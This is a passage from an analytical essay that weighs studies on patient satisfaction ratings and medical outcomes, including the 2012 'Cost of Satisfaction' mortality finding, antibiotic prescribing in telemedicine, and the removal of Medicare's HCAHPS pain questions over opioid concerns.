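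Deaths also did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups died at about the same rate as the least satisfied, and only the most satisfied group had a noticeably higher rate. Harm from pleasing patients could conceivably begin only at the highest level of satisfaction, but a steady rise would have been more convincing evidence that pleasing patients harms them.

### From pleasing care to harmful care

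Fenton and colleagues suggested that the deaths might be due to discretionary care, which patients often request although it has little or no medical benefit. On this account, a patient asks for a scan or a drug and is pleased when the doctor agrees. Some of these patients then suffer side effects, or have further treatment for something harmless that the scan found.

Earlier evidence supported parts of this account. Fenton and colleagues cited findings that patients are more satisfied when doctors do what they ask, and that doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent back pain. Medicare patients with chronic illnesses also had higher death rates in regions where doctors treated more intensively.

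But the researchers observed none of these steps. They had ratings from one year and data on admissions, spending and deaths from later. They did not know whether anyone had requested a service, whether a doctor had refused it, whether the treatment was unnecessary or had contributed to a death, or whether the doctors had admitted any uncertainty.

The sizes of the effects also fit the account poorly. The least satisfied quarter had average medical costs of $4,646 in the second year, so 8.8% more is about $400. After adjustment, about ten more people per 1,000 in the most satisfied group went into hospital that year. The extra deaths come to a little over two per 1,000 each year. If the extra admissions caused all of these deaths, they would have to kill nearly a quarter of the additional patients each year, which is hard to believe of elective treatment. Drugs and outpatient procedures could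 account for some of the deaths, but they would have to be remarkably dangerous for so little extra spending. Hays made the related objection that the estimate implies good experiences with doctors are more dangerous than major chronic diseases.

The study also provides little evidence about the payment schemes that people often cite it against. Patients gave their ratings between 2000 and 2007, before CMS published any hospital scores or tied Medicare payments to them. Some health plans already used satisfaction surveys to set doctors' pay, but Fenton and colleagues did not know which patients had doctors with such incentives.

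"The Cost of Satisfaction" suggested that relaxing incentives tied to patient satisfaction might encourage doctors to be more truthful about subjects that upset patients, such as substance abuse or the risks of a test the patient wants. That may well be right, but the study had no record of what doctors told patients, so it could not test the idea.

### Whether satisfied patients were sicker

Sick people may see their doctors more often, depend on them more and appreciate them more. They are also more likely to die. High ratings could therefore be correlated with deaths even if nobody received unnecessary care.

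Fenton and colleagues doubted this explanation. The most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied, and the link between satisfaction and deaths became stronger when they excluded the sickest people from the analysis.

Most of the same team returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), using ten more years of survey data. They studied 92,952 people, 907 of whom died within their two years in the survey. They added adjustments in stages to see whether hidden illness could explain the link between satisfaction and deaths.

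With adjustment only for social and demographic characteristics such as age, sex and income, the most satisfied quarter of patients had slightly lower odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.73 to 1.14). Adding patients' reports of their own health raised the odds ratio to 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98), and adding smoking, chronic diseases and use of medical care left it almost unchanged at 1.59. Jerant and colleagues argued that if illness explained the link, better adjustment for illness should have weakened it, but the link appeared only after adjustment for health.

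This is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, but the same pattern could arise if some people rate everything generously, including their own health. In the 2012 study, 28% of the most satisfied patients called their health excellent, compared with 16% of the least satisfied. Yet the most satisfied were six years older on average, took more prescriptions and were slightly more likely to have a chronic disease.

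Suppose that gloomy people rate their doctors and their own health accurately, while cheerful people rate both one grade too high. Among people who call their health "very good", the cheerful ones are actually only in good health, so they will die sooner than the gloomy ones. An analysis that compares people with the same self-rated health will therefore link higher satisfaction to earlier death, even if doctors treated everyone identically.

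Self-rated health is still informative. In the 2019 study, people who called their health poor had about four times the odds of dying as people who called it excellent. But the rating also partly reflects temperament, and that part causes the problem. Jerant and colleagues could have checked for this by adjusting for diagnoses and hospital records without the self-ratings, but none of their three main models did so. The final model did include a count of chronic diseases, but that count no longer predicted death once self-rated health was added, so it was a poor check on hidden illness.

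Excluding the sickest people has a similar weakness, since it relies partly on self-reported health. Temperament could produce the association without any harmful treatment, and the reported analyses do not rule this out, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole association.

Jerant and colleagues also answered the suggestion that doctors become more attentive as patients approach death. They pointed out that satisfied patients reported better health, even when the analysis excluded those who died. This is weak evidence, because a pattern among survivors cannot show how doctors treated the dying.

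The link with deaths appeared in women but not in men, which complicates any general claim that pleasing patients is dangerous. Jerant and colleagues had not predicted this difference and found it while testing several characteristics, so they called their explanations speculative. They found no sign that the link differed between 2000–2005 and later years, although satisfaction scores became more important to doctors and hospitals over that time.

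### The reanalysis of the same deaths

In the most direct challenge to the 2012 study, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed its data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They repeated the analysis for people interviewed between 2000 and 2005, leaving out those who died in the first year. Hays, a member of the team, presented the detailed results in a 2015 lecture.

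They also found more deaths among the most satisfied patients. They then separated deaths that timely medical care might have prevented from deaths it could not have prevented, such as those from advanced pancreatic cancer. The link was statistically significant only for deaths that care could not have prevented. That seems to count against Fenton and colleagues, since the quality of care should matter most for preventable deaths.

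The figures in Hays's lecture weaken this argument. The hazard ratios were almost identical, at 1.26 for deaths that care could not prevent and 1.23 for those it could. The second missed significance mainly because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths were preventable. Care may also have helped to cause some of the deaths it could not have prevented, for instance when a frail patient falls after taking a sedative. So the comparison gives some support to the idea that satisfied patients differed in underlying health, but it does not rule out harm from treatment.

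Another problem is that people rated their care only once, and more than half of the deaths came over two years later. Xu and colleagues found that more than half of respondents had moved to a different satisfaction group within a year. People in the most satisfied group both times had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with those in the least satisfied group both times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

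If treatment that pleases patients harms them, people who stay highly satisfied should be at particular risk, so this result counts somewhat against Fenton and colleagues' finding. But it comes from a smaller group, and changes in opinion would normally weaken a real link rather than create a false one. When Jerant and colleagues counted only deaths within the two-year survey period, they found a stronger association than in the original study, so the delay cannot fully explain the association.

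Xu and colleagues also examined the five questions separately. Only the question about time had a significant link with deaths. People who said clinicians always spent enough time with them had a 17% higher death rate than others. The hazard ratio was 0.98 for careful listening and 1.10 for an overall rating of 9 or 10, though the increase for the overall rating could be due to chance. Doctors usually spend longer with seriously ill patients, so the result for time fits the explanation based on illness. But with five questions tested, one modest result like this could also be a fluke.

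Hays concluded that better patient experience does not lead to inappropriate care. The reanalysis cannot establish this, because Xu and colleagues had no more information than Fenton and colleagues about which treatments were appropriate.

### Unnecessary care and ratings

Sanghavi and colleagues did measure unnecessary care in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021). They examined Medicare records for the patients of 100,743 primary care clinicians and counted eight services that rarely help the patients who receive them. These included prostate cancer blood tests for men aged 75 and over, brain scans for uncomplicated headaches and spinal injections for simple back pain.

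The researchers took the ratings from a separate and much smaller sample of each clinician's patients. A person who likes doctors may both seek more care and give higher ratings, which creates a link between the two when a study measures both in the same people. Using separate samples largely removes that link.

Clinicians whose patients received the most unnecessary care got no better ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, patients' average rating of their overall care was 9.13 in the tenth of practices with the most unnecessary care and 9.16 in the tenth with the least. Ratings of the personal doctor averaged 9.47 in both. The only substantial difference was that patients rated waiting times worse where there was more unnecessary care. Sanghavi and colleagues suggested that badly organised or overloaded practices may order quick, wasteful services instead of care that takes more time and thought.

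This is considerable evidence against the idea that doctors can raise their scores by providing more unnecessary care in general. It is less informative about patients who want a particular test, because the researchers did not know who had asked for what. Patients may also choose doctors whose habits suit them, which could hide a preference for more treatment. The primary care clinician appeared on fewer than half of the claims for these services, so patients may not have credited or blamed that clinician for the rest.

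### Studies in which better ratings go with better outcomes

Unlike the 2012 study, most research links higher patient ratings to better health. Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, summarised 55 studies and found that better experience usually went with better health, closer adherence to treatment, and greater use of screening and vaccination.

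Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019), in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, report that 77% of those 55 studies found a positive association. But the 77% is a share of individual associations. Doyle and colleagues counted 429 positive associations and 127 cases of no association. A study that tested many outcomes could therefore be counted many times, and a tiny effect counted as much as a large one. For health outcomes measured objectively, by clinicians or from records, the count was 29 positive associations and 11 cases of no association.

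A count like this shows whether most published findings are favourable, but not how much better patients do when their experience improves. Doyle and colleagues acknowledged that journals may be more willing to publish positive findings. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reached a similarly favourable conclusion and reported that better experience was associated with less use of health care. Four of its authors, including Hays, also worked on the reanalysis of the 2012 study, so the two papers are not independent judgements.

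A newer and more cautious review by King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, examined 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023. Seven found consistently positive associations between patient experience and safety, six found none and 17 had mixed results. No study linked better experience to worse safety. But King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial.

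All 30 studies concerned hospitals or other specialist care, and many measured safety by asking staff about their workplace. In the 2012 study, Fenton and colleagues asked people about all their clinicians and then counted deaths. King and colleagues' findings therefore give some reassurance about hospital surveys but don't settle the dispute over the 2012 result.

Evidence on costs conflicts too. Trinh and colleagues cite research on major surgery in which Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals with high satisfaction scores, mainly because of lower spending on care after discharge and fewer readmissions. They also cite a study that found fewer deaths after surgery at highly rated hospitals. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* (Stokes, Pelullo and colleagues, 2021) reports that counties had 18 fewer deaths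 per 100,000 people for each extra star in their health care facilities' average Yelp rating.

These findings can all be true alongside the 2012 result because they compare different things. Averaging ratings across a hospital's patients evens out much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people, so differences between hospitals show up more clearly. A well-staffed hospital may answer call buttons quickly and also notice complications early. It would then have satisfied patients and fewer deaths, even if satisfaction itself prevented none. The 2012 study compared individuals, so its results depend much more on what kind of person gives a high rating.

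Even among individuals, higher satisfaction can accompany better outcomes when the survey follows a particular episode of care. *Patient-reported experiences and outcomes following hospital care* covered 2,394 adults with chronic conditions. Those who rated their hospital care poor or very poor had more than twice the readmission risk of those who rated it very good. Only 29 patients gave such low ratings, and some may have given them because their treatment had already failed. Illness probably lowers ratings in this setting, whereas critics of Fenton and colleagues argue that illness raises them.

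### How much weight the 2012 study can bear

The association is fairly solid within this one national survey. Critics found it when they reanalysed the data, and the original team found it again in a larger sample. But neither follow-up is an independent replication, because Jerant and colleagues' larger sample includes the years that the 2012 study covered, and both follow-ups used the same five questions. Any flaw in how those questions relate to self-rated health would affect all three studies.

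The study can reasonably be used to warn against treating an individual's high rating as a sign of safe or effective care. It is much weaker evidence that doctors harm patients by trying to please them. The link it reports depends on adjustment for self-rated health, the implied harm is large for the amount of extra care, and the best direct measurement of unnecessary care found that it was not linked to higher patient ratings.

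The study provides no evidence about the sign of b, the bonus that patients might give a doctor for sounding sure. A doctor who overstated every diagnosis and one who was candid about every doubt could both have had patients in the most satisfied quarter, and Fenton and colleagues could not have told them apart.

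## Ratings after refused requests and antibiotic prescriptions

The 2012 study had no record of what patients asked their doctors for. Jerant and Fenton, who both worked on that study, later collected this information with colleagues at a university family medicine clinic. For *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests with Patient Satisfaction* (2018), they surveyed adults immediately after 1,319 visits to 56 family doctors. Patients reported whether they had requested a referral, a test or a new drug, and whether the doctor had agreed. They also answered six questions based on the CAHPS survey for doctors' offices.

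Patients made at least one request in about two thirds of visits, and doctors granted 1,441 of the 1,691 requests (85.2%), according to I.M. Matters (2017), a publication of the American College of Physicians.

The researchers ranked the visits by satisfaction from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest). They compared patients whose doctor refused a request with patients whose doctor granted the same kind of request, adjusting for factors including health, personality and worry about health. The refusal counts in the table come from *When Physicians Say No* (Magnan, Franks and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same visits that counted 228 refusals in all.

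| Request | Refusals | Difference in satisfaction rank after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a specialist | 26 | about 20 points lower |
| New drug other than pain medication or an antibiotic | 40 | about 20 points lower |
| Pain medication | 48 | about 11 points lower |
| Laboratory test | 42 | about 9 points lower |
| Antibiotic | 10 | no clear effect |

The result for antibiotics is based on about ten refusals, so the average rank has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. The study could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one for pain medication.

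The other results may overstate the penalty. The researchers relied on patients' accounts and counted a request as refused if the patient said the doctor had ignored it or only partly met it. A patient who was already annoyed may be quicker to report this. Patients with the heaviest symptom burden had about twice the odds of reporting a refusal, and people sceptical of medicine also reported more refusals.

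### What a lower rank costs a doctor

The 20 points refer to a visit's rank among all visits, not a doctor's rank among other doctors. Most patients gave very high marks, so a single lukewarm answer could lower a visit's rank considerably. A bonus usually depends on an average over many visits, most of which involve no refusal.

Suppose that in one visit out of ten, a doctor refuses a request that colleagues would have granted, and each refusal lowers that visit's rank by 20 points. The doctor's average falls by 2 points. But doctors' averages lie much closer together than the ranks of individual visits do. If the averages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 2-point drop would move a doctor from the middle of the ranking to about the 34th percentile. A doctor whose bonus required an above-average score would lose it.

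The same pattern appears nationally in England. A study of 7,800 general practices linked a 25% lower volume of antibiotic prescribing to satisfaction scores that were only 0.5% to 1% lower, according to MDDUS's *Patient satisfaction ratings linked to antibiotic prescribing* (2015). That difference corresponded to three to six percentile points in the national ranking. Antibiotic volume predicted overall satisfaction better than any of the other 12 prescribing measures in the study. The study compared different practices at one time, so it doesn't show how satisfaction changes when a practice cuts its prescribing.

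### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Antibiotics can also cause side effects such as severe diarrhoea, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Many patients want them anyway, so a doctor who prescribes well will disappoint some people.

In *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction*, Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018) analysed 8,437 visits for respiratory infections to 85 doctors on an American telemedicine service. Patients rated the doctor out of five stars after the visit. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of visits, another drug in 15% and nothing in 18%, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

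KETR's *Patients Give Doctors High Marks For Prescribing Antibiotics For Common Sniffles* reports that patients gave five stars after 90% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 86% that ended with another drug and 72% that ended with no prescription. Antibiotics had the strongest link with satisfaction of any factor in the analysis. But the rate for other drugs was also 14 points higher than the rate for no prescription, which suggests that many patients mainly wanted some treatment. Cleveland Clinic's *Prescriptions and perceived value* describes a wider study of 28,222 visits to the same service. The two leading factors in those patients' ratings were whether they got a prescription and whether they had used a coupon, which has nothing to do with how well the doctor practised.

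Some doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19% of these visits and others in 90%, and those who prescribed more had higher satisfaction scores (a correlation of 0.41). No doctor in the lower half for prescribing reached the top quarter for satisfaction, according to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). Nearly all doctors above the 90th percentile for satisfaction prescribed antibiotics more than three quarters of the time. But a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in doctors' scores, so manner, punctuality and luck could explain much of the rest.

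Martinez and colleagues could not tell which patients had wanted an antibiotic, and patients who got one may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier trial described in NEJM is better evidence of cause. It compared immediate, delayed and no antibiotic prescriptions. Patients who got the drug immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, even though they fared no better medically.

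*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of cough in several countries, did ask patients what they wanted. Of these patients, 2,349 (95%) were satisfied with the consultation. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for one, whose odds of being satisfied were about 60% lower if they did not get it. Patients who merely expected an antibiotic, or who asked for one, were no less satisfied without it.

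In the cough study, doctors' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' own answers barely more often than chance. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics to avoid a bad rating may therefore often be prescribing to patients who would have been satisfied without them.

### How ratings put pressure on prescribers

According to KETR, patients on the telemedicine service often distinguish between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars, so small differences can affect how many patients a doctor attracts. In interviews for *Integrating qualitative research methods into care improvement efforts*, doctors elsewhere who treated sinusitis named patients' expectations as the most important non-clinical reason for prescribing antibiotics, and they connected those expectations with their ratings. These interviews show what doctors believe about their own motives, which is weaker evidence than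 a change in prescribing after a change in incentives.

Martinez's team suggested excluding respiratory infection visits from doctors' overall ratings. Rita Mangione-Smith, a paediatrician who was not involved in the study, proposed rewarding doctors for bringing their prescribing rate closer to the actual rate of bacterial infection. Her proposal resembles a test of calibration, since it compares how often doctors treat infections as bacterial with how often they are bacterial. A doctor could still match the overall rate while prescribing antibiotics to the wrong patients.

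### Why the clinic and telemedicine results differ

The small number of refusals at the clinic may fully explain why the two results differ. The clinic study had about ten refused requests for antibiotics, whereas Martinez and colleagues had about 1,500 visits that ended without any prescription. The two results are compatible if refusing an antibiotic lowers a doctor's ratings in both settings.

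Evidence from emergency departments suggests that the setting matters too. *Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Conditions* (Pulia, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) examined 613 visits to two American emergency departments for conditions that usually don't need antibiotics. Patients gave the top rating after 57% of visits with an antibiotic and 64% without. After adjustment, the odds ratio for a top rating with an antibiotic was 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.14. Only the wait to see a doctor clearly affected ratings. In the telemedicine study, by contrast, an antibiotic more than tripled the odds of five stars.

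Emergency patients rated visits that lasted more than three hours on average, using a survey sent after they went home. Someone who pays about $49 for a short remote consultation about a cough has much less to judge, and may have come mainly for the prescription.

Remote care does not by itself lead to more antibiotics. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026) covered 694 American clinics and found that children got antibiotics in 34.6% of remote visits with their clinic and 46.8% of in-person visits. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) found that children were less likely to get antibiotics from a remote visit with a primary care practice than from one with a commercial service. Neither result concerns ratings,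 but together they suggest that something other than the video link explains the higher prescribing by commercial services.

Familiarity with the doctor could plausibly explain the difference between the clinic and telemedicine results. About half of the clinic patients who made requests saw their usual doctor, while telemedicine patients mostly saw strangers. Among clinic patients who reported a refusal, those who saw their usual doctor ranked the visit 12.4 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 3.5 to 21.2). Magnan and colleagues suggest that patients may accept a refusal more easily from a doctor they trust and can ask again later. However, patients generally give higher ratings to doctors they know. Without the same comparison among patients whose requests were granted, the 12.4-point difference could reflect only that general tendency.

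The time it takes to explain a refusal is a less convincing reason. Visits to the telemedicine service were about 20 seconds shorter when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, which fits the idea that agreeing is quicker than arguing. But visits were longest when the doctor prescribed a different drug, according to I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018). Visits with no prescription were shorter, so the doctors apparently did not spend much extra time explaining why a patient would leave with nothing.

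### Larger and later studies

In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) studied 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis at a different service, which trained its doctors to prescribe antibiotics sparingly and to explain why a patient did not need them. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in only 14.8% of visits and usually offered treatment for the symptoms instead, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray.

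Patients still rated visits higher when they got a prescription, giving five stars after 97.7% of visits with an antibiotic, 95.6% with another drug and 92.4% with nothing. After adjustment, an antibiotic multiplied the odds of five stars by 2.56. Kambam and colleagues questioned whether such small differences in already high ratings mean much. By their counts, visits averaged 4.97 stars with an antibiotic and 4.83 with no prescription. A doctor who gave everyone antibiotics would therefore score at most about 0.14 stars higher than one who prescribed nothing, and actual doctors differ much less than these two.

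The training may have helped, as the researchers suggest, but the study had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also covered only conditions that never warrant antibiotics, and a later period when a wider range of people used telemedicine. Ratings below five stars were less common in both groups than in the 2018 study, but patients who got nothing still gave them about three times as often as patients who got an antibiotic, a ratio similar to the earlier one.

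Each extra minute of a visit raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%. This effect did not differ detectably between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got nothing, which is further evidence against the idea that visit length matters more after a refusal.

Results for children are similar. In a study of 12,842 telemedicine visits, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic were more than three times as likely to get five stars, according to CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019). But Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth pediatric visits more likely to rate 5 stars* reports that paediatricians received higher ratings than other doctors while prescribing antibiotics less often. Experience with children, or with worried parents, may make up for not prescribing an antibiotic.

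In *I Felt Empowered* (2025), 90% of patients who consulted a pharmacist about a urinary infection rated the service 10 out of 10, and the median was 10 whether or not they got an antibiotic. Because nearly everyone gave the maximum, the survey could hardly detect a mild preference for getting one.

### Training doctors to decline

In HCPLive's *Physician ratings lowered when denying patient requests*, Jerant discussed the clinic study and recommended watchful waiting as a middle ground between granting and refusing a request. The doctor and patient agree to hold off on a test or drug for a set period and reconsider if the problem persists. This resembles "Let's see what happens", which many of Ogden's patients thought would reduce their confidence in a doctor, but watchful waiting includes a plan and a date for reconsidering.

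Two studies cited in *Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging* (Fenton, Cipri and colleagues, 2024) give some support for watchful waiting. In a Dutch randomised trial, it reduced blood testing and was acceptable to patients with unexplained symptoms. In an observational study, doctors who advised it were 40% less likely to order a low-value test (one unlikely to give useful information) that a patient had requested. Doctors who suggest waiting may already have decided against the test, so the second finding does not show that the advice caused the difference.

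Fenton's group has tried twice to teach doctors these skills. In the first trial, actors posed as patients and asked 61 primary care doctors for low-value tests. Half of the doctors then received feedback on six ways to respond without ordering the test, while the others got guidelines by email. In 155 later visits by actors, both groups ordered the requested test about a quarter of the time, according to PCORI, the research institute that funded the trial. That was less often than the researchers had expected, which made an improvement harder to detect.

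Actors were more satisfied with the doctors who had received feedback, but according to 2 Minute Medicine, those doctors used no more of the recommended techniques than the others. It is therefore unclear what the actors were rewarding. Because they were playing a part, they also had no pain or worry of their own to make a refusal unwelcome.

The second trial measured real patients' ratings. Instructors playing patients with back pain visited 25 clinicians three times each and taught them to build trust, show empathy, and express optimism while recommending a plan without a scan. Another 28 clinicians received no training. Over the following 18 months, 15.7% of the trained clinicians' back-pain visits led to a lower-back scan within 90 days, compared with 17.3% for the untrained group. Adjusting for earlier differences between the groups removed this gap.

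Patient ratings hardly differed either, at 88.6 out of 100 for trained clinicians and 88.8 for the others, across nearly 15,000 visits. The training did lead clinicians to show much more empathy in recorded test visits. But both groups already recommended waiting in most of those visits, so the training had little room to increase how often they did.

The trained clinicians did not decline more tests, so their stable ratings are not evidence that doctors can decline tests without losing approval. To test that claim, researchers would need to track doctors' ratings under a programme that reduces test ordering.

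An American urgent care network ran a campaign against unnecessary antibiotics. Average satisfaction among patients with respiratory conditions went from 4.4 before the campaign to 4.3 during it, according to *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network*. A network can apparently discourage these prescriptions without a large drop in its scores. But patients who left without an antibiotic were still less satisfied, giving an average of 4.2 in both periods, compared with 4.4 or 4.5 from those who got one.

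### Granted wishes and overstated diagnoses

Patients in these studies gave lower ratings when doctors did not give them what they wanted. The nearest chatbot equivalent to granting an unwise request is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Overconfidence is a separate fault, and none of these studies measured how confident the doctors sounded or how confident they should have been.

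The two faults could still occur together in the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic needs a reason, and can supply one by diagnosing a cold as bacterial sinusitis. Wittman and colleagues found that commercial telemedicine visits were more likely than visits with primary care practices to produce a diagnosis that warranted antibiotics. Both groups of doctors prescribed in line with their diagnoses about equally well. The commercial services may have seen patients with different illnesses, or their doctors may have chosen the diagnosis that justified the drug.

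Patients may also like a more serious diagnosis for its own sake. Kambam and colleagues found that the odds of a five-star rating were about 1.6 times as high for a diagnosis of bronchitis as for a cold, even after adjustment for prescriptions. They suggested that patients felt the bronchitis diagnosis validated their symptoms. If so, a doctor unsure which illness a patient had could gain approval by naming bronchitis with more certainty than the evidence allowed. Researchers would need an independent diagnosis to compare with the one the patient heard to find out whether doctors do this.

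## Opioids and Medicare's hospital survey questions about pain

At the family medicine clinic, patients whose doctor refused them pain medication ranked the visit about 11 points lower. Some of the drugs patients want for pain are opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. More than 47,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2014, and more than 60% of those deaths involved an opioid, according to Time magazine. By then Medicare was adjusting hospitals' pay based partly on what patients said about their pain, and many doctors believed this was making the opioid epidemic worse.

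### How the pain questions came and went

HCAHPS originally had three questions about pain. Patients first said whether they had needed medicine for pain. Those who said yes then reported how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often the staff did "everything they could" to help. CMS published hospitals' pain scores from 2008 and used them in setting payment from 2012, according to its *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure for the HCAHPS Survey* (2017).

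Critics feared that these questions rewarded hospitals for giving out opioids. "It's hard to make them happy without a narcotic," Nick Sawyer, a health-policy fellow in emergency medicine, told Time in 2016. Time's main example was Bill Sullivan, an emergency doctor in rural Illinois. A man with abdominal pain and a long history of opioid prescriptions asked Sullivan for Dilaudid, a potent opioid. Sullivan refused, which Time said may have put his hospital at financial risk.

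That example is a poor fit for the payment rules. HCAHPS surveys only patients admitted to hospital, so the man's opinion could have affected Medicare's payments only if he was admitted. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic* reports that CMS later acknowledged some hospitals were using HCAHPS results to judge their emergency departments, although it had not designed the survey for that.

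Little money was at stake, too. In the medical journal JAMA, CMS doctors replied to the critics that patient ratings made up 30% of a hospital's score in fiscal year 2015, and that pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of those ratings. Pain was worth at most about 4 of the 100 points, and the whole score affected only a pool of 1.5% of base payments. Going from the worst possible pain score to the best would have changed a hospital's Medicare income by well under 1%.

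The campaign succeeded anyway. In April 2016, two senators from each party sponsored a bill to separate payment from the pain questions, and a similar House bill also had support from both parties. CMS (2016) proposed the change that July and made it final in November. It admitted the lack of evidence both times. In November, it wrote that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect", but that it would remove the questions from the payment formula to eliminate "any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications".

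The change applied from fiscal year 2018. CMS said it acted out of "an abundance of caution" and knew of no scientific studies supporting an association between pain scores and opioid prescribing. It kept publishing the pain scores because they were the only nationally comparable data on how well hospitals managed pain. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the removal, but its complaint had been about the publication of the scores, which continued.

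CMS had meanwhile been testing questions about how staff talked with patients about pain, instead of how well they relieved it, and in early 2016 it tried them on patients from 51 hospitals. The two it chose are about how often staff talked with patients about how much pain they had and about how to treat it. It also tested a third, on whether staff had described the possible side effects of pain medicine in a way the patient could understand, and 76% of patients said yes. CMS left this question out because it fitted poorly with the other two and distinguished less reliably between hospitals. These are sound statistical reasons, but it was the only one of the three questions about telling patients what might go wrong.

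The new questions went into use in January 2018. Within months, CMS proposed to drop them too, starting in 2022, after hearing that staff might still feel pressure to prescribe opioids to improve scores. Congress then passed the SUPPORT Act, a law on opioid addiction with a section on the HCAHPS pain questions. CMS (2018) announced the final decision that November, citing the law, a presidential commission's recommendations and the wish to avoid encouraging overprescribing. It dropped the questions for patients discharged from October 2019, a year before it had originally planned to publish the first scores from them.

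CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) also strongly recommended that hospitals not add their own pain questions. Later revisions have brought the survey back to 32 questions, but none is about pain. The closest are the questions about new medicines of any kind, including painkillers.

The survey no longer asks about pain, but patients who feel that the staff ignored their pain can still lower a hospital's score by giving it a low overall rating on the 0-to-10 scale. In the 2016 test, patients' answers about conversations on pain correlated at 0.51 with that rating.

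### What doctors say about the pressure

The critics' most direct evidence comes from doctors. Time cites a 2014 survey in which over 48% of doctors reported prescribing inappropriate opioids because of patient satisfaction questions. One wrote that drug seekers "are well aware of the patient satisfaction scores" and use them as a threat.

For *The Association of Patient Satisfaction-Based Incentives with Primary Care Physician Opioid Prescribing* (2018), Carrico, Mahoney and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to all 1,404 members of the Colorado Academy of Family Physicians and received 146 replies. Of the 39 doctors with financial incentives tied to satisfaction surveys, 14 (36%) said the surveys had at least a slight impact on their opioid prescribing, compared with 8 (12%) of the 66 whose practices used surveys without incentives.

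The gap of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though with so few doctors its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 41 points. The larger problem is that only 10.4% of the doctors replied. Those who resent satisfaction bonuses had the most reason to answer a questionnaire about the harm surveys do, and they may also be the most likely to report harm. Carrico and colleagues did not ask whether the surveys had led doctors to prescribe more or less, and they had no prescription records to check the answers against. Even among the doctors with incentives, nearly two thirds reported no impact.

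Interviews give a better idea of how the pressure feels. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians named Medicare's payment policy as a cause of inappropriate opioid use. They also blamed the movement to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", which staff recorded as routinely as pulse and temperature. One hospital doctor said a hospital "does not get paid" unless it controls patients' pain. Medicare never had such a rule, and the real penalty was many times smaller, but the doctor may well have prescribed as if the rule existed.

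Emergency doctors seem more likely to believe that patients like getting opioids than that opioids improve survey scores. In a survey cited in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021), half of emergency doctors believed that patients were more satisfied when given opioids, but only about 30% believed that the scores were higher.

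### Hospitals that prescribe more

If opioids raise scores on the survey's pain questions, hospitals that prescribe more of them should score higher. Lee, Hu, Brummett and colleagues (2017), in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores*, looked for this pattern at 47 hospitals in Michigan. They added up the opioids that surgical patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge, converted them to equivalent amounts of morphine, and divided the hospitals into fifths.

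An average of 69.5% of patients said their pain was always well controlled in the nine hospitals that prescribed least, compared with 69.1% in the nine that prescribed most. Adjusting for the kinds of patients and their earlier opioid use made no difference, according to AJMC, a journal of managed care. Lee and colleagues concluded that hospitals in Michigan could probably prescribe less without hurting their scores or income.

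This is the right comparison for a hospital manager deciding on a policy, and it is reassuring. But the patients all had the same private insurer, and the survey questions were about pain during the hospital stay, while Lee and colleagues counted drugs that patients obtained after going home. A nurse who gave morphine readily on the ward could have raised the hospital's pain score without affecting the prescription count.

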